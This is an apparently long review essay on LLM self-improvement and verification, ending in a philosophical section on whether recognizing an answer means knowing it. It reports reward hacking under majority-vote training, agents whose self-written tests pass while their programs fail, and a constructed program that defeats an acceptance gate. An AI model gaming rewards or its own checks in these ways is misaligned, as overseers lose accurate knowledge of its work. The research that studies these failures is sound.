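Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict how much a model would gain over many rounds. They tracked the model's uncertainty, meaning the average negative log-probability of its answers. U_s is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, and U_v is the uncertainty of an answer that the model selected from 16 samples using its own verdicts and probabilities. The difference G = U_s − U_v is their version of the gap. They assume that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

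dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b), with α greater than β.

Ordinary answers therefore improve faster than selected ones, and the gap shrinks:

G(t) = (G_0 − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t) + b/k.

In total, U_s falls by α/(α − β) times (G_0 − b/k), where G_0 is the starting gap and b/k is the gap at which progress stops. If α is three times β, b is zero and the gap starts at 2, then U_s falls by 3 and U_v falls by 1. The gap is then zero, so neither changes further. A model with a larger starting gap can gain more, but its gain is still limited.

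The predicted curves closely fitted the measurements for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in all four settings plotted (R² above 0.9). Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 44% on MATH and from 73% to 88% on GSM8K. The good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, though, because many processes that gradually slow down look exponential. The training also directly minimizes U_v, so uncertainty would fall even if the model were becoming confident in wrong answers.

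Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with 3,000 answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised MATH scores by 0.6 points for Phi-4-mini and 2.3 for Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama's score by 1.2 points. Llama on GSM8K was also the only case where the DeepSeek answers made the training set less accurate. Adding the answers early or late made little difference, provided the model had time to learn from them.

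### Why the gap closes

When Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Larger models didn't keep improving for longer. When the model judged its answers with one-word labels instead of written justifications, the gap nearly vanished after the first round. The same leveling off occurred on MATH.

If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the model mostly produces answers that the verifier accepts, so a second round has little to discard. The wrong answers that the verifier accepts remain, and more of the same filtering can't remove them.

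Self-training also made the models' answers less varied. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, which suggests that the models were losing rare right answers they couldn't recognize. A model that gets a question right in 2% of its samples has a 92% chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts. If the model misjudges those right answers and training cuts the 2% to 0.2%, that chance falls to 23%. Average accuracy hardly changes, but later rounds will have far fewer right answers to select from.

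Song and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the verifier. Qwen-1.5 7B lost no diversity when it was trained with the true answers as labels, but it still lost diversity when the verifier was Qwen-1.5 72B, which is a better judge. So the loss seems to come from mistaken verdicts rather than from a model training on its own output.

### Training on majority votes

Shafayat and colleagues used reinforcement learning with majority votes instead of verdicts. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each problem 32 times and received a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. The votes changed as the model changed. The researchers trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on recent math contests.

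The model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy with each of the three problem collections. With two of them, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. The third, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from a training site for mathematics competitions. With DAPO, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of what training on the true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

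The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximized the reward, which is highest for a unanimous vote whether or not the answer is right. The same thing happened on MATH after enough training.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to set aside 1% of the problems with their true answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. Another was to take all the votes from the original model and never update them, which kept training stable and worked about as well. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Training then stayed stable through three passes, and the model did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers to all of DAPO. The researchers could identify easy problems by the size of the majority, so this method didn't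 need an answer key.

The success of the fixed votes suggests that the original model's majority answers already contained most of the benefit. Training made the model more likely to reach such answers on its first attempt, as the sharpening account predicts. The model also improved on new problems, so it didn't merely memorize the answers.

This is the strongest evidence here that a model can make large gains with no outside information about which answers are right. However, people supplied the problems and chose ones with short answers that a program can compare. Majority voting wouldn't work for essays or long proofs, where two good answers rarely match.

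### Asking a model to correct itself

A simpler approach is to skip the training and ask a model to review its answer and fix any mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) also wrote about the limits of self-verification in reasoning and planning.

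Those results are about older models not specifically trained for the task. Researchers have since mostly avoided the problem by using outside information. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and report that almost every new system that revises its own output relies on an outside signal, such as the result of running code or a retrieved document. Unaided self-correction still seems to have some value when a model can recheck explicit requirements, as opposed to open-ended reasoning.

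The survey also points out that companies reveal only part of how they improve their models. Most of the training experiments described here used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may understate what the largest models can gain.

### Teaching a verifier with the solution in view

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a model to find its own mistakes. They started from the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution by itself, but can when shown a correct solution for comparison.

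Researchers used two copies of Qwen3-8B as verifiers. The first received the problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, while the second received only the problem and the attempt. They trained the second copy to give the same verdicts and explanations as the first, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts. After training, it judged attempts without reference solutions.

They then paired this verifier with an unchanged Qwen3-8B as the generator. When the verifier rejected a solution, it explained why, and the generator tried again, for up to 20 rounds. They tested the pair on two groups of science questions: the "hardest", which the generator had got wrong in every trial attempt, and the "hard", which it had got right less than 20% of the time.

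| System | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| With untrained self-verification | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| With the trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0% | 23.6% |

Untrained self-verification was almost useless, much as the 2023 results suggest. With the trained verifier, the small model did better than one with about 30 times as many parameters. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On hard problems, accuracy after the last round was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems, the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%.

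Both the verdicts and the explanations mattered. In one test on mathematics, the researchers gave the generator the true verdict on each attempt and varied only the explanation. On hard problems, comments from an untrained verifier added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2. Explaining a mistake can help the generator reach answers it would rarely sample, while filtering can only choose among the answers it has sampled.

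Outside information entered only during training, as reference solutions and the correct answers used for the reward. The verifier had no outside help when it judged new problems, so it must have learned something general about finding mistakes. In mathematics, the researchers had also removed test problems that closely resembled training problems.

Next, Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator inside this loop. They started from a version that had stopped improving under standard reinforcement learning, and rewarded it when its solution after feedback was correct. This training also improved its first attempts, before any feedback. They then repeated the training with and without reference solutions. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems.

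| How they trained the generator | Reference solutions? | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning only | No | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With feedback from itself | No | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| By completing half-finished reference solutions | Yes | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| With feedback from the trained verifier | Yes | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The model's own feedback produced about 80% of the improvement in first attempts and 70% after 20 rounds. Most of the benefit in mathematics therefore didn't depend on reference solutions, though it still required an answer key, because all four versions earned rewards for correct final answers. The comparison doesn't cover the science questions, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 1.5% to 21.0% would remain without reference solutions.

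Training inside the loop didn't seem to reduce the variety of answers in the way Song and colleagues observed. Pass@k generally improved over the first ten rounds of feedback, though for large k it later declined. Since the reward came from an answer key, this fits Song and colleagues' finding that true labels prevent the loss of diversity. (Whether such training gives a model new abilities or brings out existing ones is a question for a later section.)

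### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A solution with bad reasoning can still match the answer key, because two mistakes can cancel out. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether removing such solutions would keep self-training from leveling off.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, another small Qwen model, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems. A program kept a solution only if its answer was correct and its reasoning passed three checks. At least 80% of the calculations the program could parse had to match its own results. Quantities with the same name couldn't change sharply without explanation, and counts had to be non-negative whole numbers. These checks removed about a third of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang then fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions and repeated the process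 for five rounds.

| What the program kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Solutions matching the majority answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Solutions with the correct answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers with reasoning that passed | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The answer key alone did barely better than majority voting, and the difference is smaller than the one to two points by which repeated tests of the same model varied. The reasoning checks had a lead too large to be explained by that noise. Their lead also held on MATH problems, which were not part of the training. Accuracy there rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the reasoning checks, but only to 46.2% with the answer key alone.

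The answer key and the program that does arithmetic in this experiment both came from outside the model. The model didn't judge any of its own reasoning, so the experiment is evidence for external checkers rather than self-verification.

It is also less certain that the checks worked by removing flawed reasoning. The consistency check only matches names in the text, so it can reject sound solutions. Longer solutions have more places for a mismatch, so the checks may have favored short ones. The test cut the model off after 2,048 tokens, so a model that had learned to be brief could have scored better just by finishing more often. Comparing the lengths of the kept solutions, or repeating the test with a much higher limit, would help separate the two explanations. The study also used only one model.

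### Agents that write their own tests

Tests written by someone else give an agent an external check on its program, but an agent that writes both the program and the tests can make the same mistake in both.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this with five Atari games. Seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each wrote a program to play a game and a set of tests for it, then revised both over ten rounds. The models' weights stayed the same, so any improvement had to be in the code. The researchers scored the programs with a separate evaluation that the models never saw.

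In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 70% on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than one that chose its moves at random. In Pong, six of the seven programs lost by the maximum possible margin. GPT-5.5's programs had perfect scores on the model's own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored zero.

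The experiment's design caused part of this failure, because the hidden evaluation changed the games in ways the models couldn't see, such as sometimes repeating the player's previous action. A test suite might have measured the original game fairly well and still missed the problem. But real programs also run into conditions their programmers didn't foresee, and passing the tests gave the models no sign of the problem.

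Stricter rules for the tests didn't help much. Guo and colleagues tried allowing only changes that made the tests stronger and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial one. In the game Breakout, four of six models ended up with worse programs under each rule than with no rule.

The researchers then added a hidden audit, which compared each new program with the current one on games the model couldn't see. If the new program was clearly worse, the system kept the old one. The model learned only whether its program had passed. All six models produced better Breakout programs on average with the audit than without it, and Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

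However, much of the benefit may come from being able to go back to an earlier version. In a smaller comparison, four models each made the same number of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the models' own tests decided whether to keep the old version, and 15.4 with the audit. Self-written tests therefore delivered about four-fifths of the audit's improvement, more than the paper's title suggests.

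The audit can also be wrong. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the audit accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score on the separate evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues give a general limit on any rule for accepting changes. Let D be the largest difference between the probability of seeing some piece of evidence when a change is good and the probability of seeing it when the change is bad. Then

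false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D.

If a model's tests pass 95% of good changes and 85% of bad ones, and the system has no other evidence, D is 0.1 and the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Flipping a coin would give 100%. Other self-written tests may be more informative, but a cleverer rule can't make up for evidence that looks nearly the same for good and bad changes.

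### Can an automatic check always be right?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that takes an AI system's current code, p, and a proposed replacement, q, and always decides whether to accept q. A fully reliable gate would accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The researchers prove that no such gate exists if q can be any program.

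Suppose a system succeeds if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes a replacement that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- if the gate accepts the replacement, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement;
- if the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a genuine improvement.

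The gate is wrong either way. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code as this trick requires.

Moser and colleagues show that an easier task is also impossible. The gate receives a list of proposals, possibly endless, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. A gate that makes random choices can't do this either, if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every case. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a program that makes the gate fail, but such a program still exists.

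Under the theorem, a gate can still easily avoid one of the two errors, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. More usefully, it can accept only replacements that come with a machine-checkable proof of improvement. Such a gate never accepts a bad change, though it misses infinitely many good ones. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult people, and the researchers stress that it doesn't rule out self-improvement. They acknowledge that, for a gate that judges single proposals, it is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute.

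The theorem does not apply to practical systems because they set limits. Suppose a success counts only if the program finishes within T steps, and the gate considers at most B proposals, each of which must arrive within a time limit. The gate can then run every proposal and return one that scores better than the current program, if there is one. The trick no longer works because the replacement would have to run the whole gate within T steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

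The guarantee now covers only success within the time limit, which can differ from what people want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise a system's measured score while reducing the number of tasks it can solve. In an example with ten tasks, the first program can solve all ten but takes too long on each, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one of the slow tasks but unable to solve another. After five updates, the program scores five, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten.

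The gate applied its standard correctly every time, and nobody tried to fool it. A longer time limit would have revealed the loss, so the researchers recommend periodically rechecking the system with a larger budget.

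## Is recognizing an answer a way of knowing it?

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Meno also asks, even if Socrates came across it, "how will you know that it's the unknown thing you're looking for?" (translation quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox*). The same puzzle applies to a model that picks out right answers it can't produce.

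Socrates replies that learning is a kind of remembering. To show this, he asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to double the area of a two-by-two square. The boy suggests doubling the sides, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, and then tries sides of three, which gives 9. Socrates draws a new square on the diagonal of the old one, and the boy agrees, step by step, that its area is 8. Since nobody had taught the boy this, Socrates concludes that the true opinions were in him all along.

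But the boy had a simpler way to reach the answer. The new square consists of four triangles, each half the size of the original square, so he could work out its area by counting them. He could do this without having met the answer before, as long as he understood the drawing.

### Knowing what would count as an answer

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used Meno's paradox to argue for tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Simpson (2026) explains in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno* that Polanyi reasoned that if people could state everything they know, they could never recognize a problem or look for its solution. Scientists do both, so they must know more than they can state.

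In *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, Bradie replies that we can escape the paradox without tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, agrees, and in *Discussion* (1977) he credits Bradie with finding the paradox's false premise, that someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem left to solve.

The host with six rules for a guest list can recognize a list that satisfies them without having had any idea which list it would be, so the premise is false.

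This answers Meno only when there is a way to test the answer. Reasoning about the name "Ouagadougou" can't reveal whether it is the capital of Burkina Faso, so someone who picks it from a list of African cities has to rely on something they learned earlier. Recognition can therefore come from a test or from memory, and only recognition from memory suggests that the person already knew the answer.

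### The word ending in "mt"

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Readers may have to think for some time before they come up with "dreamt". (The puzzle is based on one that Lawrence Powers published in 1978, using the word "deny".)

Readers couldn't answer at once, which is odd because they already had all the information they needed. They knew that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that it ends in "mt", they might have thought, "I knew that already."

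Elga and Rayo's explanation is that people can have information available for one purpose but not another. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but finding out who has a given number takes seconds with the book sorted by number and may take hours with the ordinary one. Similarly, people can easily spell a word they are given, but can't easily find a word from its last two letters.

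Their other example is a man called Jack, who rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden. He can immediately say that she lives in apartment 23-H if someone asks how he knows her, but he can't come up with her name if someone asks who lives in 23-H.

Asking whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H doesn't help, because he should be able to answer both questions if he does and neither if he doesn't. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to describe his information relative to an elicitation condition, the situation or question in which he might use it. They list these conditions in an "access table."

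The same kind of table can describe a model partway through Davidson and colleagues' training on invented facts, when it could confirm the cure for a disease but not name it:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Someone names a drug and asks whether it cures Blue Striped Axzazari | Hoibalbali is the cure |
| Someone asks which drug cures Blue Striped Axzazari | Nothing relevant |

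Real models' verdicts were well above chance but not perfect. Elga and Rayo allow for this by letting each row contain probabilities instead of plain facts.

### How many rows should a table have?

If every slightly different question gets its own row, an access table becomes a list of everything a person or model does, which fits the behavior perfectly but doesn't explain it. Several philosophers have raised this worry. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, makes the more general point that some way of pairing information with situations will always match what a subject does, so the theory needs extra constraints to be more than a complicated redescription of behavior.

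Elga and Rayo answer that a good table should have enough rows to account for as much of the subject's rational behavior as possible, but few enough to describe that behavior systematically. They don't require the rows to correspond to parts of the brain, so that two creatures with very different brains can count as having the same information.

That leaves a lot to judgment, but with language models researchers can at least test a table on questions they didn't use to write it. The first row above implies that the model will also pick Hoibalbali from a list of drugs and say no when someone names another drug. If it does, the row describes something general. If its verdict changes whenever the question says "is a treatment for" instead of "cures", the row was too broad. A table that needed a separate row for every wording would give little reason to say the model knows the answer.

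### Does each row contain too much?

A more technical objection concerns what goes in the rows. Elga and Rayo prefer to represent information by the possibilities it leaves open. A "possible world" is a complete way things could be, and someone has a piece of information if it is true in every possible world they haven't ruled out. Anything that follows logically from the information is also true in all those worlds, so anyone who has the premises of a proof automatically has its conclusion, however long the proof is. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

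Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that dividing the mind into rows only makes the problem smaller. The division can help explain why someone with one premise in one row and another premise elsewhere might never put them together. But if a single row contains two premises and a few rules of inference, it also contains everything that follows from them, including conclusions that would take an expert hours to reach. A first-year logic student can easily keep two premises and a rule in mind without knowing all the theorems.

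One reply Bjerring and Tang consider is to divide the mind so finely that no row of the table ever contains two premises and a rule. But then we couldn't use the table to predict even that someone who accepts "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will accept that there are many fountains in Rome. Another reply is that people know a rule in general without noticing every case it applies to. Bjerring and Tang answer that this usually happens when someone hasn't grasped the structure of a sentence, whereas the student understands all the sentences involved.

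The third reply relies on attention and is the closest to Elga and Rayo's own theory. They require a row to respect only obvious consequences among the sentences that a person is attending to. Bjerring and Tang object that a new conclusion may be built entirely from parts the person already has in mind, so it is unclear why the person would not be attending to it.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* gives a better answer by dropping the assumption that a row contains all the consequences of what is in it. The paper describes a simple machine that takes two formulas and tries to turn the first into the second by applying a rule. If it succeeds within a time limit, it reports that the first entails the second. The machine can confirm that A entails B and that B entails C but run out of time checking whether A entails C. Its limited processing explains this failure, so there is no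 need to posit separate rows.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, also thinks separate rows are too crude. He points out that people can often combine two or three facts but fail to combine seven or eight. A poor chess player may know where every piece can go and still not see that a move allows checkmate in two.

Allowing for processing makes Elga and Rayo's account less neutral about how minds work, but the change seems worthwhile. The objection leaves their tables for Jack and for the invented drug almost unchanged, because each concerns a single remembered fact that doesn't depend on a long proof. The problem arises when a person would have to work out the answer.

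### Factoring a number

Someone who can multiply needs only a few seconds to confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97. A hundred times 89 is 8,900, and subtracting three times 89, or 267, leaves 8,633. That person probably wouldn't have known the two factors before seeing them.

An access table for this person would look just like the one for the model and the drug. The person can quickly access the information that 89 and 97 are the factors when someone proposes them, but not when someone asks for the factors. Elga and Rayo accept this result because their tables record whether a person can use information quickly, not whether the person had stored it. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand.

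That is reasonable for predicting behavior. It doesn't show what a person knew beforehand, because they may have worked out the answer only when asked, as a seller who prints a book on demand didn't have a copy when the order came in.

Not everyone would draw the line here. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) lists a factoring example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker among the puzzles that resemble "dreamt". Schwarz writes that in hard cases like his chess game, people already know, in a sense, what they fail to see. He explained to his daughter why a number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is, and thinks that every step only made explicit what she knew.

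There may be such a sense, but another example in the same paper by Elga and Rayo suggests that it isn't the ordinary one. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within reach. Obviously he should read it, even if he already has all the premises he needs. If he knew the answer in the ordinary sense, he would have no reason to read the note.

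Some encryption systems rely on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. If someone revealed the primes, anyone with a computer could confirm them. If being able to confirm an answer meant already knowing it, nobody could keep those primes secret.

### The argument from recognition to prior knowledge

Spelling out the argument shows where it goes wrong. Suppose that someone who couldn't produce an answer recognizes it when it is offered.

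1. They accept the right answer and reject wrong ones.
2. They could do this reliably only by using information that separates the right answer from the wrong ones.
3. They had this information before they saw the answer.
4. The information included the fact that this answer is right.
5. Anyone who has a fact in this way knows it.
6. So they knew the answer before they saw it.

The first four premises are plausible for the invented drug. The models distinguished Hoibalbali from other drugs by drawing on the training sentences, which stated the fact in question. Anyone who denies that the models knew the cure has to reject premise 5 and say that knowing a fact takes more than having it available for some purposes.

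In the factoring case, the argument fails at premise 4. The useful information the person had beforehand was how to multiply, which applies equally to every pair of numbers and includes nothing specific to these two. Whoever asked the question supplied the numbers 89 and 97, and the person found that their product is 8,633 by multiplying them.

A defender could reply that having the rules of arithmetic is a way of having the factors, because the rules imply them. But this brings back the problem of logical omniscience, since everyone who knows the rules would then know everything they imply, including primes that are kept secret.

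Premise 4 can fail for ordinary facts too. Someone who accepts "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the Volvo B58 only because both names contain "Volvo" is relying on real information, but it is information about how companies name things.

Comparison with someone who has the same general skills but has never come across the fact can help to tell these cases apart. If that person can recognize the answer just as well, recognition is no evidence of earlier knowledge. Anyone who can multiply passes the factoring test without having seen the number 8,633, but nobody who missed the training sentences could say what Hoibalbali cures. Language models require this comparison because the type of question doesn't show whether a model is relying on memory. A model may well have read a table of factors that includes 8,633, in which case it could recognize 89 and 97 from memory.

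Producing an answer doesn't prove that someone already knew it, either. A person asked to factor 8,633 may notice that it is 16 less than 8,649, or 93² − 4². That equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), so the factors are 89 and 97. The person has found the answer within seconds and without help, but didn't know it before working it out.

### Stored beliefs and readiness to believe

Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe fits these cases well. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely comes to mind, but he still believes it when he is thinking about something else.

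A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief one does not yet hold. Most people have never considered whether 8,633 is larger than 17. If asked, they would immediately say that it is, but they would be forming the belief then, from their understanding of numbers, rather than recalling it.

On this account, Jack has a dispositional belief about his neighbor that he can't always retrieve. The person who can multiply has only a disposition to believe that the factors are 89 and 97, which takes effect only when someone proposes them. Response speed doesn't distinguish a dispositional belief from a disposition to believe, since comparing 8,633 with 17 takes less time than remembering most names.

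Before he is asked about apartment 23-H, Jack already has something that a stranger with the same intelligence lacks. We could still treat him like the person who multiplies, and say that he has no belief about the apartment until a question prompts one. Elga and Rayo ask what would then explain why he comes up with "23-H" so effortlessly when he hears his neighbor's name. The natural answer is that he remembers it, and calling this a memory instead of a belief doesn't remove the difference between him and the stranger.

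The word "stored" needs some care when we apply the distinction to a language model. Training adjusts the same numerical weights whether the model is learning a drug's name or how to multiply, and the model doesn't keep a separate file of sentences it believes. We can ask whether training on a particular fact changed the weights in a way that the model's verdict depends on. For the invented drug it did, since before the training the models had no way to tell the cure from other drugs.

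### Does knowing require producing the answer?

Someone may argue that knowing an answer means being able to give it when asked, so recognizing it isn't enough, even when the recognition comes from memory. A doctor who can't think of the right drug until a colleague mentions it is in a worse position than one who can name it, and an examiner would be right to give the first doctor no marks.

But people can often produce a fact in response to one question and not another. Jack can supply the apartment number but not the name, although both answers express the same fact. If knowing a fact requires being able to produce every part of it from every other part, very few people know the things they have learned. If producing one part is enough, Jack knows who lives in 23-H even while he can't recall the name.

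People can also show what they know without stating it. To turn right on a bicycle, a rider typically starts by steering left. Elga and Rayo note that competent riders do this all the time, but that most would say to steer right if asked how to make the turn.

The opposite view is that recognition is enough. Elga and Rayo cite a principle that David Lewis tentatively endorsed in 1996, which says that a person knows something if any compartment of their mind knows it. A single row of an access table would then be enough for knowledge, and the model would know what cures Blue Striped Axzazari.

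Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding principle for belief. They describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but confidently describes a fat, beardless man to a sketch artist. If one row were enough for belief, the witness would believe both that the criminal had a beard and that he didn't. The principle also wouldn't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones.

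Models can be in much the same position. Some of Davidson and colleagues' models named a new answer but still accepted the old one. A table of the answers these models give to each kind of question describes them better than saying they believe both.

Elga and Rayo suggest saying that someone believes something if their access table predicts enough of the behavior people associate with that belief. This allows for cases with some of that behavior but not enough to settle whether the person holds the belief.

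### In-between cases

Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that such cases are common. A person may sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent and yet react to people in ways that suggest otherwise. In his view, it isn't quite right to say either that this person believes the races are equally intelligent or that they don't, because "believes" is vague, like "tall", and some people are borderline cases.

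An earlier example of Schwitzgebel's is closer to recognizing facts. In his first year at university, he lived across the hall from a student called Konstantin, whose surname he knew well. By the age of eighty he will have forgotten it. For many years in between, he will remember it in some circumstances and not in others, and there seems to be no single moment at which the belief disappears.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, isn't convinced by Schwitzgebel's example. He points out that the ability to retrieve a memory might disappear suddenly while the memory remains intact. He also objects that Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall the surname even in his first year if he had been drunk enough. If failing to recall something in some circumstances makes a belief in-between, then all beliefs are in-between.

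The objection about drink has a fairly good answer. Being very drunk interferes with nearly everything a person can do, so a drunk person's failures are little evidence about any one belief. Like Jack, a model that answers most questions normally but can't name the cure for a particular disease has a gap in one specific place.

Rowbottom proposes using degrees of belief instead. A person may be certain that p is false given background information B and certain that it is true given B₁, which he writes as D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1. An in-between belief might then be one whose degree is highly sensitive to context. This approach seems to suit language models, which assign actual probabilities to their answers. But a degree of belief that depends on context is very close to a row in an access table, so we still have to say which situation we mean.

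He also doubts that we can measure a belief by the proportion of its typical behavior that a person shows. Someone who skates warily and shudders at the ice, but tells other skaters that it is safe, may be certain that the ice is thin and want them to fall in. It is also unclear how many kinds of behavior there are to count. These problems make it hard to score how fully a model believes something, but they don't show that every case has a definite answer. If a model reliably confirms a cure it can't name, "in between" seems a fair description of its belief.

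Whether it is also a fair description of its knowledge is less obvious, because knowledge and belief may come apart.

### Correct answers without conviction

In 1966, Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. He often gives the right dates for events such as Queen Elizabeth's death, although he feels he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the dates without believing them. Jean's case is roughly the reverse of the invented-drug case, in which the model labels the right answer correct but can't produce it.

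Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it, and David Armstrong replied that Jean's case isn't clear enough to test a theory. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) presented a version of the case to people on a university campus. In their story, Kate has studied hard and recited the date to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, decides she'll have to guess and writes "1603", which is correct.

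Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. Across five stories of different kinds, 77% said the main character knew the fact and 41% said the character believed it.

The answers depended partly on the wording. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, perhaps because "think" can mean little more than "suspect". A survey can't settle what knowledge is, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel don't claim that it can. They want to show that knowledge without belief isn't obviously absurd, so that anyone who rejects it has to give an argument.

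They suggest an explanation based on Gilbert Ryle's work, in which knowing something means having the capacity to get it right, and believing it means tending to act and think accordingly. Kate has the capacity, since the date is in her memory and can guide what she writes, but for that minute she lacks the tendency. On this account, a model that recognizes the right drug may also know the cure, since it can get the answer right under suitable conditions, even if it is somewhere between believing and not believing it.

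By itself, though, the capacity to get things right is too weak a test for knowledge. The person who can multiply can get the factors right once someone proposes them. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also assume that Kate wrote "1603" because of the right kind of trace from her earlier learning. If she had picked a year at random and been lucky, she wouldn't have known it. By the same condition, the model would know the cure, but the person wouldn't know the factors of 8,633 without having learned them before.

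### A respondent who says yes to everything

Any account of recognition must also address a respondent who says yes to every question. This respondent confirms that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, but would also confirm that Paris is.

The view that knowledge requires production gives the right result here, since the respondent never names a capital. But it has a problem with a similar respondent who answers every question about capitals by reading out the index of an atlas. "Ouagadougou" will certainly be among the names, and this respondent doesn't know the capital either. (Answers that turn up only after many attempts raise further issues, which the next section takes up.)

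If recognition meant only accepting the right answer, the view that recognition suffices for knowledge would imply that a respondent who says "yes" to every answer knows everything. Defenders of the view therefore need to require that the respondent would also have rejected wrong answers. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defines access in a way that includes this requirement. On its definition, a system has access to a piece of information, for the purpose of some behavior, if it is disposed to make the behavior depend on the information, so that it would do one thing if the information were present and wouldn't do it otherwise. The respondent lacks access because its "yes" doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

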